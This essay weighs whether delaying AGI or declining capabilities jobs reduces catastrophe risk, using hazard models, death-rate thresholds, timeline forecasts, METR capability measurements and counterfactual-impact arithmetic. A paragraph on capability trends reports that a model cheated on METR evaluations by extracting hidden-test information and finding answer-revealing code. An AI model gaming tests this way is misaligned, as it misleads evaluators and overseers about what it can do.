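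In this model, delay helps only if researchers learn things in the extra time that make later systems safer. Otherwise, each month of delay adds danger. A slower lab still takes all the same steps, so the total step hazard is unchanged, while the state hazard has longer to build up.

Added up over the takeoff, the hazard comes to a cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan defines the value of a month as

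V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x),

where *x* is the share of computing power that labs spend on capabilities research. The numerator is the hazard that a small increase in this share adds, and τ(x) is the number of months it saves. Suppose labs that spend 50 per cent raise their share to 51. The takeoff ends about 0.11 months (three days) sooner, and the cumulative hazard rises by about 0.009. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 0.083 for a whole month.

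Gan writes this as 8.3 per cent a month, meaning that one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.083, from a total of about 1.39. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73. Longer delays lower the probability further. In one of Gan's cases, stretching the takeoff from 18 months to 30 lowers it to 47 per cent.

**These numbers are what Gan calls scenario inputs, not estimates of the real danger.** The 18-month takeoff, the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and the judgement that strict safety rules would reduce that chance to 40 per cent all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan treats those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The model therefore assumes that a year of waiting greatly reduces the risk, so its results cannot be evidence for that claim.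 *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes.

The model is more useful for showing how the value of a month's pause changes during the takeoff. At the start, a pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117, because the systems are still fairly safe and nearly all the danger lies ahead. The reduction shrinks as development goes on, and after month 15.9 of the 18 a pause does more harm than good, because using the existing system for another month adds more hazard than the knowledge gained could remove from the little development that remains.

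The turning point depends on how the lab uses its computing power during the pause. Pausing stops being worthwhile at month 16.7 if the lab moves its capabilities researchers' computing power into safety research, and at month 14.8 if it gives all its computing power to customers.

Gan's model also gives a result similar to Bostrom's about fast and slow progress. As safety research becomes more productive, the value of a month first rises and then falls, because better research removes more of the remaining hazard each month but also leaves less to remove.

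Bostrom and Gan disagree, however, about when to pause. Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation favours pausing at the end, while the best time in Gan's basic scenario is the very beginning. In that scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 15 per cent.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* tests two reasons for delaying a pause: safety research may become more productive as AI improves, and early findings may not apply to later systems. If productivity triples by the end of the takeoff, the best starting date does not change. If half of the early knowledge is lost, the date moves only to month 2. With both changes, the best start is month 9, and the later pause lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

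A larger burst of progress, such as the one Bostrom expects, might be a reason to pause even later. But his advice also depends on the finished system being fairly safe while researchers study it. If developers can keep it isolated, the main harm of a late pause is that people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime. A late pause prolongs the most dangerous part of development if the system is already in wide use or could escape.

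### How much safety a month has to buy

Gan's hazard figures leave out the people who die of ordinary causes while AGI is delayed. A simple calculation, which is neither Gan's nor Bostrom's, can compare the two. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 5.2 million a month, or roughly 0.065 per cent (0.00065) of eight billion people. If AGI would end all these deaths, a month's delay saves lives only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by more than that.

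This threshold does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. When the risk is high, earlier AGI is less likely to save the people who would die during a delay, so waiting loses fewer lives in expectation. But lowering the cumulative hazard by a given amount also raises the probability of survival by less, and the two effects cancel. If AGI would prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the threshold is half as high.

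The threshold changes with what people count.

| What counts | Fall in cumulative hazard needed for each month of delay |
|---|---|
| Lives, if AGI would end all ordinary deaths | 0.065% |
| Life-years, if AGI would postpone each death by ten years | 0.013% |
| Life-years, using Bostrom's long-run death rate | 0.21% |
| Future generations, with other extinction risks at 14% by 2100 | 0.015% |

Counting life-years can raise or lower the figure. If AGI gave everyone 1,400 more years, an old person and a young one would lose about the same by dying just before it arrived, and the threshold would stay close to 0.065 per cent. If it postponed each death by only ten years, people who died during the delay would lose ten years each, while the average victim of an extinction would lose about 50 (the present 40 plus the extra ten). The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a month of delay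 would then be only a fifth as large.

The higher figure of 0.21 per cent comes from Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 per cent a year. That rate suits a delay of decades better than one of a month, because most people alive today will live past next year.

If **future generations** count, ordinary deaths matter much less than extinction. With 1,000 future lives for each person now alive, the 0.065 per cent falls below 0.0001 per cent. The threshold then depends on the other dangers that AGI might remove.

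GiveWell, which evaluates charities, built a model of this comparison for the years 2015 to 2100. It used a survey of participants at a Future of Humanity Institute conference. Their median estimate was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100, including five percentage points from AI. Spread evenly over the period, the other 14 points amount to about 0.015 per cent a month.

The resulting advice is to wait far longer than Bostrom recommends. In one of his examples, the risk from AI starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. Replacing the yearly death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes lengthens the recommended wait before launch from nine years to 32, when the risk will have fallen to 1.7 per cent.

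In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) examined the same trade-off between AI and other existential threats. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks, so giving them better safety techniques might not always make the world safer, because they might launch sooner.

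In Gan's scenario, the value of a month at racing speed is more than 100 times the basic threshold of 0.065 per cent, and about 40 times the highest figure in the table. The scenario assumes a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the value stays above the threshold at much lower levels of risk. If the whole hazard is scaled down until the total risk is 5 per cent, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, the value of a month is about 0.3 per cent, which still exceeds every figure in the table. It drops to 0.065 per cent only when the total risk is about 1 per cent.

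The assumed productivity of safety research matters much more. If a month of research teaches nothing that protects later systems, an extra month has negative value however high the risk of catastrophe. The case for delay therefore needs evidence that safety research works, as well as evidence of danger. Gan's scenario also starts only when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so it is of little use for estimating the value of a month gained or lost before then.

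### Overhangs, rivals and serial time

Some people who take the danger seriously think that faster progress now could make AGI safer. One of their arguments is that delay could create an overhang, a stock of unused resources that would make later progress more abrupt. Bostrom warns that if AI development paused while hardware and algorithms kept improving, ending the pause could cause explosive advances, and the world would have missed its chance to learn from weaker systems. McAleese likewise lists a hardware overhang among the factors that could increase the risk from AI.

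The same can happen with money. Expert 6, a respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey, suggests that spending more on large models now would leave less room for spending to jump around the time of AGI. The world would then spend longer with systems just short of AGI, which would draw attention to alignment, make it easier to study by experiment, and give institutions time to adapt. Expert 6 adds that the extra spending would probably also pay for research that brings AGI closer. The argument also weakens as companies approach the most they can afford to spend, because the overhang is then mostly gone.

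*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a rough size for the hardware effect. In its scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a lab that pauses for a year has four times as much when it resumes. The lab could keep its original pace by giving capabilities research an eighth of its computing power instead of half. If it returns to half, research at any given level of capability runs twice as fast as it would have without the pause.

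In the scenario, a year's pause leaves a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the lab returns to its original pace, and 20 per cent if it returns to its original share of computing power. The pause also starts six weeks later in the second case, so the overhang may explain only part of the difference. Both figures are far below the 75 per cent chance without a pause, so on these assumptions an overhang reduces the benefit of waiting but does not cancel it.

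The model may still underestimate the loss from an overhang, because its step hazard depends on how far capability rises and not on how suddenly. The loss would be greater if abrupt progress is more dangerous than gradual progress of the same size.

Another argument for speed is that fewer organisations would be building AGI if it came soon. Expert 4 counts this as a benefit, since a few developers can agree more easily than many. But Expert 4 also lists drawbacks of short timelines, such as less time for alignment and governance and less time for careful people to reach positions of influence, and thinks the benefits and drawbacks are of comparable size.

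The number of rivals also depends partly on how fast AI advances. Expert 5 objects to displays of impressive capabilities because they attract new companies and researchers to the field, and Expert 6 warns that capabilities work can encourage others to invest. Someone who publishes an advance to bring AGI closer may therefore face more competitors when it arrives, even though less time has passed.

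The best argument for speed may be that some safety work needs capable models. Researchers can't fully test a method for supervising systems that outperform their supervisors until they have such systems. More capable AI may also do part of the research. Bostrom makes essentially the same claim about a burst of progress once AGI exists, and it could mean that safety researchers would achieve more in an early month with a capable model than in a year without one.

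Expert 3 accepts that such work exists but argues that AI safety also needs serial time, meaning time for steps that must happen in order and that extra researchers can't speed up. The example is a problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI and ten years with it, in a world that would last only five years after AGI arrives. Hurrying towards AGI would be fatal in this case, even though AGI would double the speed of the work, because the world would end before the problem was solved.

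If progress on the problem simply adds up, researchers complete a twentieth of it in each year before AGI and a tenth in each year after. They complete half of it in the five years after AGI, so AGI has to be at least ten years away for them to finish in time. If someone brings AGI forward to eight years away, researchers will have completed only 90 per cent of the work by the deadline.

In the example, for each year sooner that AGI arrives, researchers finish a twentieth less of the solution beforehand, which they could make up in six months with AGI. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile if it lengthens the safe period after AGI by more than half a year for every year saved. It could do that if the leading developer then had fewer rivals, and so more time before someone reckless caught up, or if the overhang were smaller. If earlier AGI doesn't lengthen the safe period, faster research with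 capable models is no reason to build them sooner.

If AGI sped up the work much more, so that the same problem took two years instead of ten, the five-year period would be long enough even if nobody had started beforehand. Expert 3 thinks some predictable obstacles will still take serial time, but admits that few people can tell which ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a claim by Dario Amodei that current models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. This is some evidence for the more hopeful case, but the slowest steps may not have become faster.

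Many other objections to delay concern particular ways of causing it. Bostrom warns that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push development towards less scrupulous countries or the military, require an oppressive system of enforcement, or become permanent. These are serious problems for a government planning a moratorium, but they hardly apply to an engineer who turns down a capabilities job, since any resulting delay requires no treaty or enforcement. For that engineer, the main question about timing is whether the people working on safety would use the extra days well.

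## How soon AGI is coming, and what that changes

The value of an extra day of safety research and most of a capabilities researcher's effect on the world both depend on how soon AGI arrives. A discovery such as the engineer's cheaper training method puts the whole field ahead at first, but the lead shrinks as other people rediscover the method or replace it.

If AGI arrives next year, most of the lead from the discovery survives and AGI comes sooner. Over 25 years, almost all of that lead disappears, leaving only the discovery's ordinary effects. A long interval also gives people time to correct mistakes. Safety researchers can catch up with a new capability, and a government can restrain a company that turns out to be careless.

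### One researcher and three dates

In this example, a researcher joins a frontier lab in January 2027 to do capabilities research. All the figures are invented except the 170,000 deaths a day and the world population of eight billion.

Each year of her work brings AGI forward by an hour, and half of any lead disappears every two years. Each year of her work also leads to products that save 200 lives. If AGI arrives at the start of 2028, it has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone. Safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. If AGI goes well, it ends all ordinary deaths.

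Bringing AGI forward by an hour in 2028 adds enough risk to cause about 19,200 deaths in expectation. It also saves about 5,700 people who would have died just before AGI arrived, so the net loss is about 13,600 lives (figures are rounded). By 2050 the risk has fallen to 2 per cent. Bringing AGI forward by an hour then causes only 1,900 expected deaths and saves 6,900 people, so earlier arrival saves more lives than it takes.

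She could do safety research instead. Each year of it removes a hundred-thousandth of the remaining risk, and this effect fades at the same rate as a capabilities lead. The table shows the expected number of lives she saves, with losses as negative numbers.

| What she does from 2027 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2035 | AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research for three years, then a job outside AI | −13,400 | −500 | +600 |
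| Capabilities research until AGI arrives | −13,400 | −7,400 | +21,800 |
| Capabilities research for three years, then safety research | −13,400 | +21,000 | +6,000 |
| Safety research until AGI arrives | +16,000 | +24,500 | +5,400 |

If AGI arrives in 2028, the first three plans have the same result, because she never gets the chance to change jobs. So if she plans to learn the trade on a capabilities team and switch to safety later, she is betting that AGI won't arrive before she switches. If she leaves after three years and AGI arrives in 2050, she will have brought it forward by about eight seconds, and nearly all the good she has done will have come from ordinary products.

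She doesn't know which column applies to her. If 2028 and 2050 were the only possibilities, three years of capabilities research would be worthwhile only if the odds of 2028 were below about one in 23.

### Two inferences that need another premise

If AGI is far away, it follows that capabilities research done now is harmless, because any lead it creates will fade before AGI arrives. This doesn't hold for a whole career, though people sometimes conclude that it does. If AGI arrives in the early 2050s, someone still at the lab in 2050 will be speeding up the last few years of development, too late for the lead to fade.

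In the table, staying until 2050 does a great deal of good, but only because safety research has cut the risk to 2 per cent by then. If the risk were still 20 per cent in 2050 and falling by a tenth a year, the same career would lead to the loss of about 42,000 lives. Bostrom expects only moderate progress on safety until AGI exists, so the risk may not fall to 2 per cent by 2050. Even at 2 per cent, the gain becomes a loss for anyone who considers extinction more than about 4.4 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

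Some kinds of harm may not fade. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord said it is an unexpected safety advantage that current models reason in written steps people can read. He thinks research that made models much more capable but their reasoning illegible could be among the most harmful ever done. If the whole industry adopted such a method, it might not return to legible reasoning, even if AGI were still far off.

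The opposite inference is that the work must be harmful because AGI is near. This holds only if the work brings AGI closer or makes it more dangerous, and if a later arrival would be better. Safety research doesn't meet the first condition, and in the example a year of it just before AGI is worth ten times as much if AGI arrives in 2028 as if it arrives in 2050. Capabilities research may not meet the second. If safety research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, earlier arrival saves lives on balance once the risk is below about 7 per cent, and the median AI researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues put the risk at 5 per cent.

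### Where forecasts stand

Forecasters mean different things by the arrival of AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast for a superhuman AI researcher. That milestone is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress.

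The Forecasting Research Institute gives its panel of experts a different definition. According to Lee (2026), in a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be scored, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the AI must outperform professionals in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a human. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions on "weakly general AI" and on the first general AI system.

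| Forecaster and date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

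The last row assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability of that is 80 per cent, so a typical member gives AGI only about a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and it is much earlier than the group's previous ones. According to Lee, Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the group, expected in April that an automated coder would arrive in 2028. The group defines this as an AI that the leading company would give up its human software engineers to keep. By November, the whole team expected a more demanding milestone, the superhuman researcher, in 2027.

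Ord describes a delay that could reconcile some of these dates. An AI might become extremely intelligent inside a data centre and still, like a brilliant new graduate, lack the contacts or experience that a senior job requires. He thinks acquiring them could take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If AI took over AI research in 2027 and needed another 20 years to master the slowest office jobs, the AI Futures Project would be right about its milestone and the expert panel's median would be off by only a few years.

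But the AI Futures forecasters don't expect such a long delay. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That standard is about as demanding as the panel's, so the two groups disagree about timing as well as definitions.

The dates of the forecasts explain part of the gap. Ord and the panel answered before METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a report in November on the pace of progress at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call that report the biggest reason for their new date. Later that month, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to Inc. Russia.

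Others are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people most worried about AI generally expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

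Some sceptics reject the current approach. In September 2026 the French magazine *Alliancy* reported that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. That month the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was AGI. Neither claim is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. A critic of language models could still expect it soon if they thought a better method was close.

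### What the capability trends measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For several years it doubled every few months. By mid-2026 it had become almost impossible to interpret, because the test had too few long tasks and METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable.

Models had also learned to cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model used trial submissions to extract information about hidden tests, and in another task it found source code that revealed the answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR scored attempts to cheat.

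In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure with a new test that has much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a full working year in mid-2028.

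The models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, works best when a computer can check the answer. Code and mathematics are easy to check, but a choice of research direction is hard to check because its value may take months to show.

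Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it estimated that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Ramez Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that each five-point rise in the index has corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon at 80 per cent success, so the index too implies a doubling about every four months. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

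Naam prefers records of real work inside AI companies. In these records, models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks only about nine minutes long at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and impossible requests. The horizon he derives from the index is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, which would take less than two years at the pace of the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October. These are the best figures available on the work that matters most for short timelines, though they may understate progress, because researchers decide which tasks to hand over to the models and probably choose harder ones as the models improve.

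### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, forecasts based on the old pace will predict AGI too late. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the document was less certain, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup.

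METR's staff then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

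The central estimate comes largely from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which rose 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Naam suggests that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but that answers only part of the objection.

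Outsiders can't resolve the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster too (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

People also dispute what counts as doubling. Under Anthropic's safety policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already reached this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But METR warns that progress between 2023 and 2025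 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes. In that case, twice the recent rate could still be less than twice the fastest earlier rate.

Cotra argues that a doubled pace would mean a much larger change in the work of researchers. Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better algorithms. If algorithms normally supply a share *s* of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling total progress requires algorithmic progress to speed up by a factor of

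k = 1 + 1/s.

*k* is 3 when algorithms supply half the progress and 2.5 when they supply two-thirds. Research on algorithms also needs computing power for experiments. If experiments and labour matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a smaller effect from AI and gets a range of four to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

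Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, so their match with Cotra's figure adds little support for that figure.

The AI Futures forecasters had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 at less than 4 per cent. Their new extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Many of their methods depend on the same short stretch of data from one company, so the apparent agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

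### Whether agency is the hard part

These numbers reflect a disagreement about which abilities are hard to build. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, researchers at Epoch AI, debated it on the organisation's podcast in 2025. Their milestone was US economic growth of more than 5 per cent a year, which Barnett expected in 10 to 15 years and Erdil in 30 to 35.

Both accepted that AI had made great progress in mathematics and programming. They disagreed about agency, meaning the ability to pursue a goal through a messy situation, and to notice mistakes and change the plan. Erdil thought agency was much harder than specialised skill and saw no clear trend of improvement.

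One of his examples was a puzzle with 16 computer files, one of which holds a password. If any file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too, so the password must be in the last file. The models opened files at random. In another puzzle, finding a password earned $3 and each of ten files cost $1 to open. The sensible choice was not to play, but the models played.

Erdil also appealed to evolution, since movement and everyday planning have been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning. A chess grandmaster is much better than an average player at chess but hardly better at walking. This suggests that natural selection has already refined the skills everyone shares, and that engineers may find them hard to reproduce.

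Barnett had seen the same failures, including models getting stuck in loops while browsing the web, but he thought engineers might fix them within a few years. Games, language and mathematics had each looked difficult until researchers found a method that worked at scale. He thought that perhaps only one or two such obstacles remained, and that much larger-scale reinforcement learning might remove them.

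Erdil replied that the earlier successes had come during a decade in which computing power for AI grew about a billionfold. If computing power grew only another thousandfold by 2030, that might be enough to solve one more problem, and not necessarily agency. He also expected new obstacles to appear as researchers overcame the old ones.

The evidence since then is mixed. Models that can finish a week-long task must be able to keep to a plan and recover from errors, at least when the goal is clear. That counts against the strongest version of Erdil's view, and the models he tested with his puzzles are now well out of date. But METR's results on open-ended tasks still fit his distinction between skill and judgement.

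Agency in everyday life may matter less if AI can automate AI research without it. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, points out that AI is best at mathematics and coding, the skills this research needs. But she also cites a finding that the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on large increases in computing power, which automated researchers could not supply by thinking faster. Ord adds that success may depend on whether progress comes mostly from many small improvements, which current models may manage, or from rare new ideas, which they had not yet shown they could produce.

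Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he cannot rule out its arrival within months. He recommends that some people prepare for early AGI, when the world will be least ready, while others work on treaties, institutions and technical methods that need many years. This is sensible advice for safety work, because a project that suits the wrong date is usually just wasted. It is a weaker defence for a capabilities researcher who is counting on AGI arriving late, because if it comes early, their work will have helped to bring it closer, whatever other people were preparing for.

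## How much one researcher changes

A capabilities researcher who is wrong about the date of AGI will have brought it closer by some amount. The examples so far have assumed that each year of work brings it an hour closer, but the true figure could be seconds or months, depending largely on who else would have done the same work.

A person's counterfactual effect is

**Effect** = V(she takes the job) − V(she does not),

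where V is the expected value of everything that happens in each case, to everyone. Both terms include what she does, what the next candidate does, and how the lab fares with one or the other.

Credit differs from counterfactual effect because shares of credit for a result have to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose a training method needs a mathematician to find it and an engineer to make it run, and nobody else could do either job. Each has a counterfactual effect equal to the whole method, because it wouldn't exist without them, but a fair split of the credit gives them half each. If two engineers find the same bug on the same afternoon, both deserve some credit, but neither made much difference. A researcher whose name is on half of a lab's important papers may therefore have changed its progress by much more than half or by almost nothing.

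### When someone else would take the job

Replaceability is the idea that a person's true effect in a job is smaller than it looks because someone else would have filled the post. In its early days, 80,000 Hours introduced it with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations but saves fewer than 100 extra lives, because another surgeon would have performed most of them. Some readers concluded that the harm done in a harmful job doesn't count. 80,000 Hours rejected that inference in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) and apologised for having sometimes presented the idea too simply.

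One researcher's effect can be smaller than it looks and still be large. If someone else would have caused half of a great harm anyway, the other half is still a great harm. A researcher who turns down a job is also seldom fully replaced. The employer may find nobody else suitable at the same salary, and the person who gets the offer is usually the best candidate, sometimes by a wide margin.

Economists can put the question in terms of the whole labour market. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* asks how many more jobs of a given type come into being, on average, when one more person joins the pool of people who want them. In the textbook model of supply and demand, the newcomer pushes pay down slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave. The number of extra jobs is

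e_d / (e_d + e_s),

where e_d measures how strongly hiring responds to pay, and e_s how strongly the supply of workers does. If the two are equal, each newcomer adds half a job. If employers are four times as responsive as workers, the figure is 0.8, and if they are a quarter as responsive, it is 0.2. A lab that would hire any number of sufficiently good people is near the top of the range. One with more good applicants than it has computing power for them to use is near the bottom.

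Suppose, using invented figures, that an engineer would bring AGI forward by 60 minutes for each year she works at a lab. If she declines the job, there is a 70 per cent chance that the lab hires a runner-up, who would bring it forward by 45 minutes a year, and a 30 per cent chance that the post stays empty. Without her, the lab would bring AGI forward by an average of 31.5 minutes a year through that post, so her effect on the lab's work is 28.5 minutes a year. Her overall effect also depends on what the runner-up does elsewhere if she takes the job.

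If the runner-up leaves AI when she takes the job, 28.5 minutes is also her effect on the date of AGI. But if a rival lab creates a new post for him and he is just as productive there, the 31.5 minutes are no longer subtracted, and her effect is the full hour, because the field has gained a researcher even though her lab could have replaced her quite easily.

The forum post *Replaceability with differing priorities* draws a related conclusion about jobs that someone equally suitable would have filled. The main effect of taking such a job may be the work the displaced candidate does instead, which will serve that candidate's priorities. For example, if an engineer beats an equally good rival to a safety job, her effect depends on whether the rival finds other safety work or trains larger models.

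If a researcher would otherwise have done safety research, her taking a capabilities job also means losing that work. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey says that a talented person who chooses safety over capabilities has twice the impact, by both gaining time before AGI and speeding up alignment, though "twice" is right only if the two effects are the same size.

### The average researcher and the exceptional one

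Expert 8's rough estimate was that a year of work by one more researcher brings AGI forward by about an hour and a half. This assumes that progress is proportional to the number of researchers and that there are about 6,000 of them, based on the number of authors who attended the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the main gatherings in machine learning. Expert 8 added that companies already had financial incentives worth billions of dollars to do capabilities work and would soon have more, so a few newcomers worried about AI would hardly change the pace.

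Limited computing power makes the estimate smaller. When a lab has a fixed stock of chips, each new researcher leaves fewer chips for everyone else's experiments. If output rises with the square root of labour, as in Cotra's calculation, the estimate falls from an hour and a half to about 45 minutes.

Even large changes in research effort may move the date only modestly. In the takeoff model Gan uses, cutting the share of computing power that labs give to capabilities research from 50 per cent to 25 lengthens an 18-month takeoff by only about four months. One reason is that Gan assumes quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles its pace. Another is that a slower lab has more computing power by the time it reaches each later stage.

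The weak part of Expert 8's estimate is the number 6,000, because most conference authors don't work on the bottlenecks to AGI. Expert 6 thinks the biggest bottleneck is the efficiency of training large models, and would not count most academic machine learning as work on it. If only 500 people were working on the bottlenecks, one more would bring AGI forward by more than 17 hours for each year they worked.

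An average also hides differences between people. Expert 9 thinks that talent in AI is extremely concentrated. If 100 of the 6,000 produced half of all progress (an invented split), each of them would bring AGI forward by about 44 hours a year, and each of the others by about 45 minutes. A newcomer with a 1 in 60 chance of joining the top group would still bring it forward by an hour and a half a year on average. The average doesn't apply to someone with a record of important discoveries.

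Researchers' pay gives some support to Expert 9. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago argues that talent is the main constraint on AI and points to Meta's offer of a billion dollars to a single researcher, who turned it down until the company reportedly added another half a billion. Companies don't offer that much if the next candidate is nearly as good. But they also pay for an advantage over their rivals, so a top researcher who changes labs may be worth that much to the new employer while the field as a whole moves at about the same speed.

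Ideas can have much larger effects than labour because they are very easy to copy. If three labs of equal size adopt a method that saves 1 per cent of their computing power, the total saving is three times what one lab would save alone. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and every competitor could use it because Google published it.

People who never do research can also greatly affect its pace. Expert 1 singles out raising money for a lab and publicising its results as jobs with unusual influence over capabilities. Counting researchers is the wrong way to measure the effect of such jobs.

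### Working alongside AI agents

AI agents now do part of the research, and how this changes a human's contribution depends on whether the agents can do the whole job. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally good researchers, and their agents grow to do as much work as another 9,000. If the agents can do everything a researcher does, one person's share of the work falls from a thousandth to a ten-thousandth. In that case, a lab with enough chips could also fill a vacancy by running more agents, with almost no loss of work.

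Suppose instead that half of every project is coding, which agents finish almost at once, and the other half is deciding what to try and judging the results, which only people can do. Each researcher completes twice as many projects, and one more person still adds a thousandth to the field's output. Differences between researchers may matter even more, because a great deal of machine work now depends on whether they choose a good direction.

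There is only indirect evidence about which of these is closer to the truth. The models failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which suggests that research still needs human judgement. On the other hand, Anthropic's staff estimated that they were 12 times as productive. If they are right, and people can't skip any part of a project, they must be handing at least eleven-twelfths of the work to agents. Agents that learned to do the rest would make the human unnecessary.

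One reason to doubt the twelvefold figure is that someone with a fast assistant may take on many tasks that weren't worth doing before, so the amount of work rises more than its value. Neither finding measures how much a lab would slow down if one researcher left.

Faster research also leaves less time to save. If a takeoff lasts nine months instead of 18, Gan's formula implies that the same proportional increase in research input saves over a third less time. A human researcher's effect on when the takeoff ends could therefore shrink even if people remained essential.

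### A small effect on a very large stake

The following arithmetic is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a person who adds 0.03 per cent to the whole industry's research input throughout the takeoff, after allowing for anyone who would have replaced her. That is about twice Expert 8's figure of one in 6,000.

In Gan's model, raising labs' research share from 50 to 51 per cent increases research input by 2 per cent and ends the takeoff 0.11 months sooner. The researcher adds 0.03 per cent, about a 67th as much, so she ends it about 0.0017 months, or 1.2 hours, sooner.

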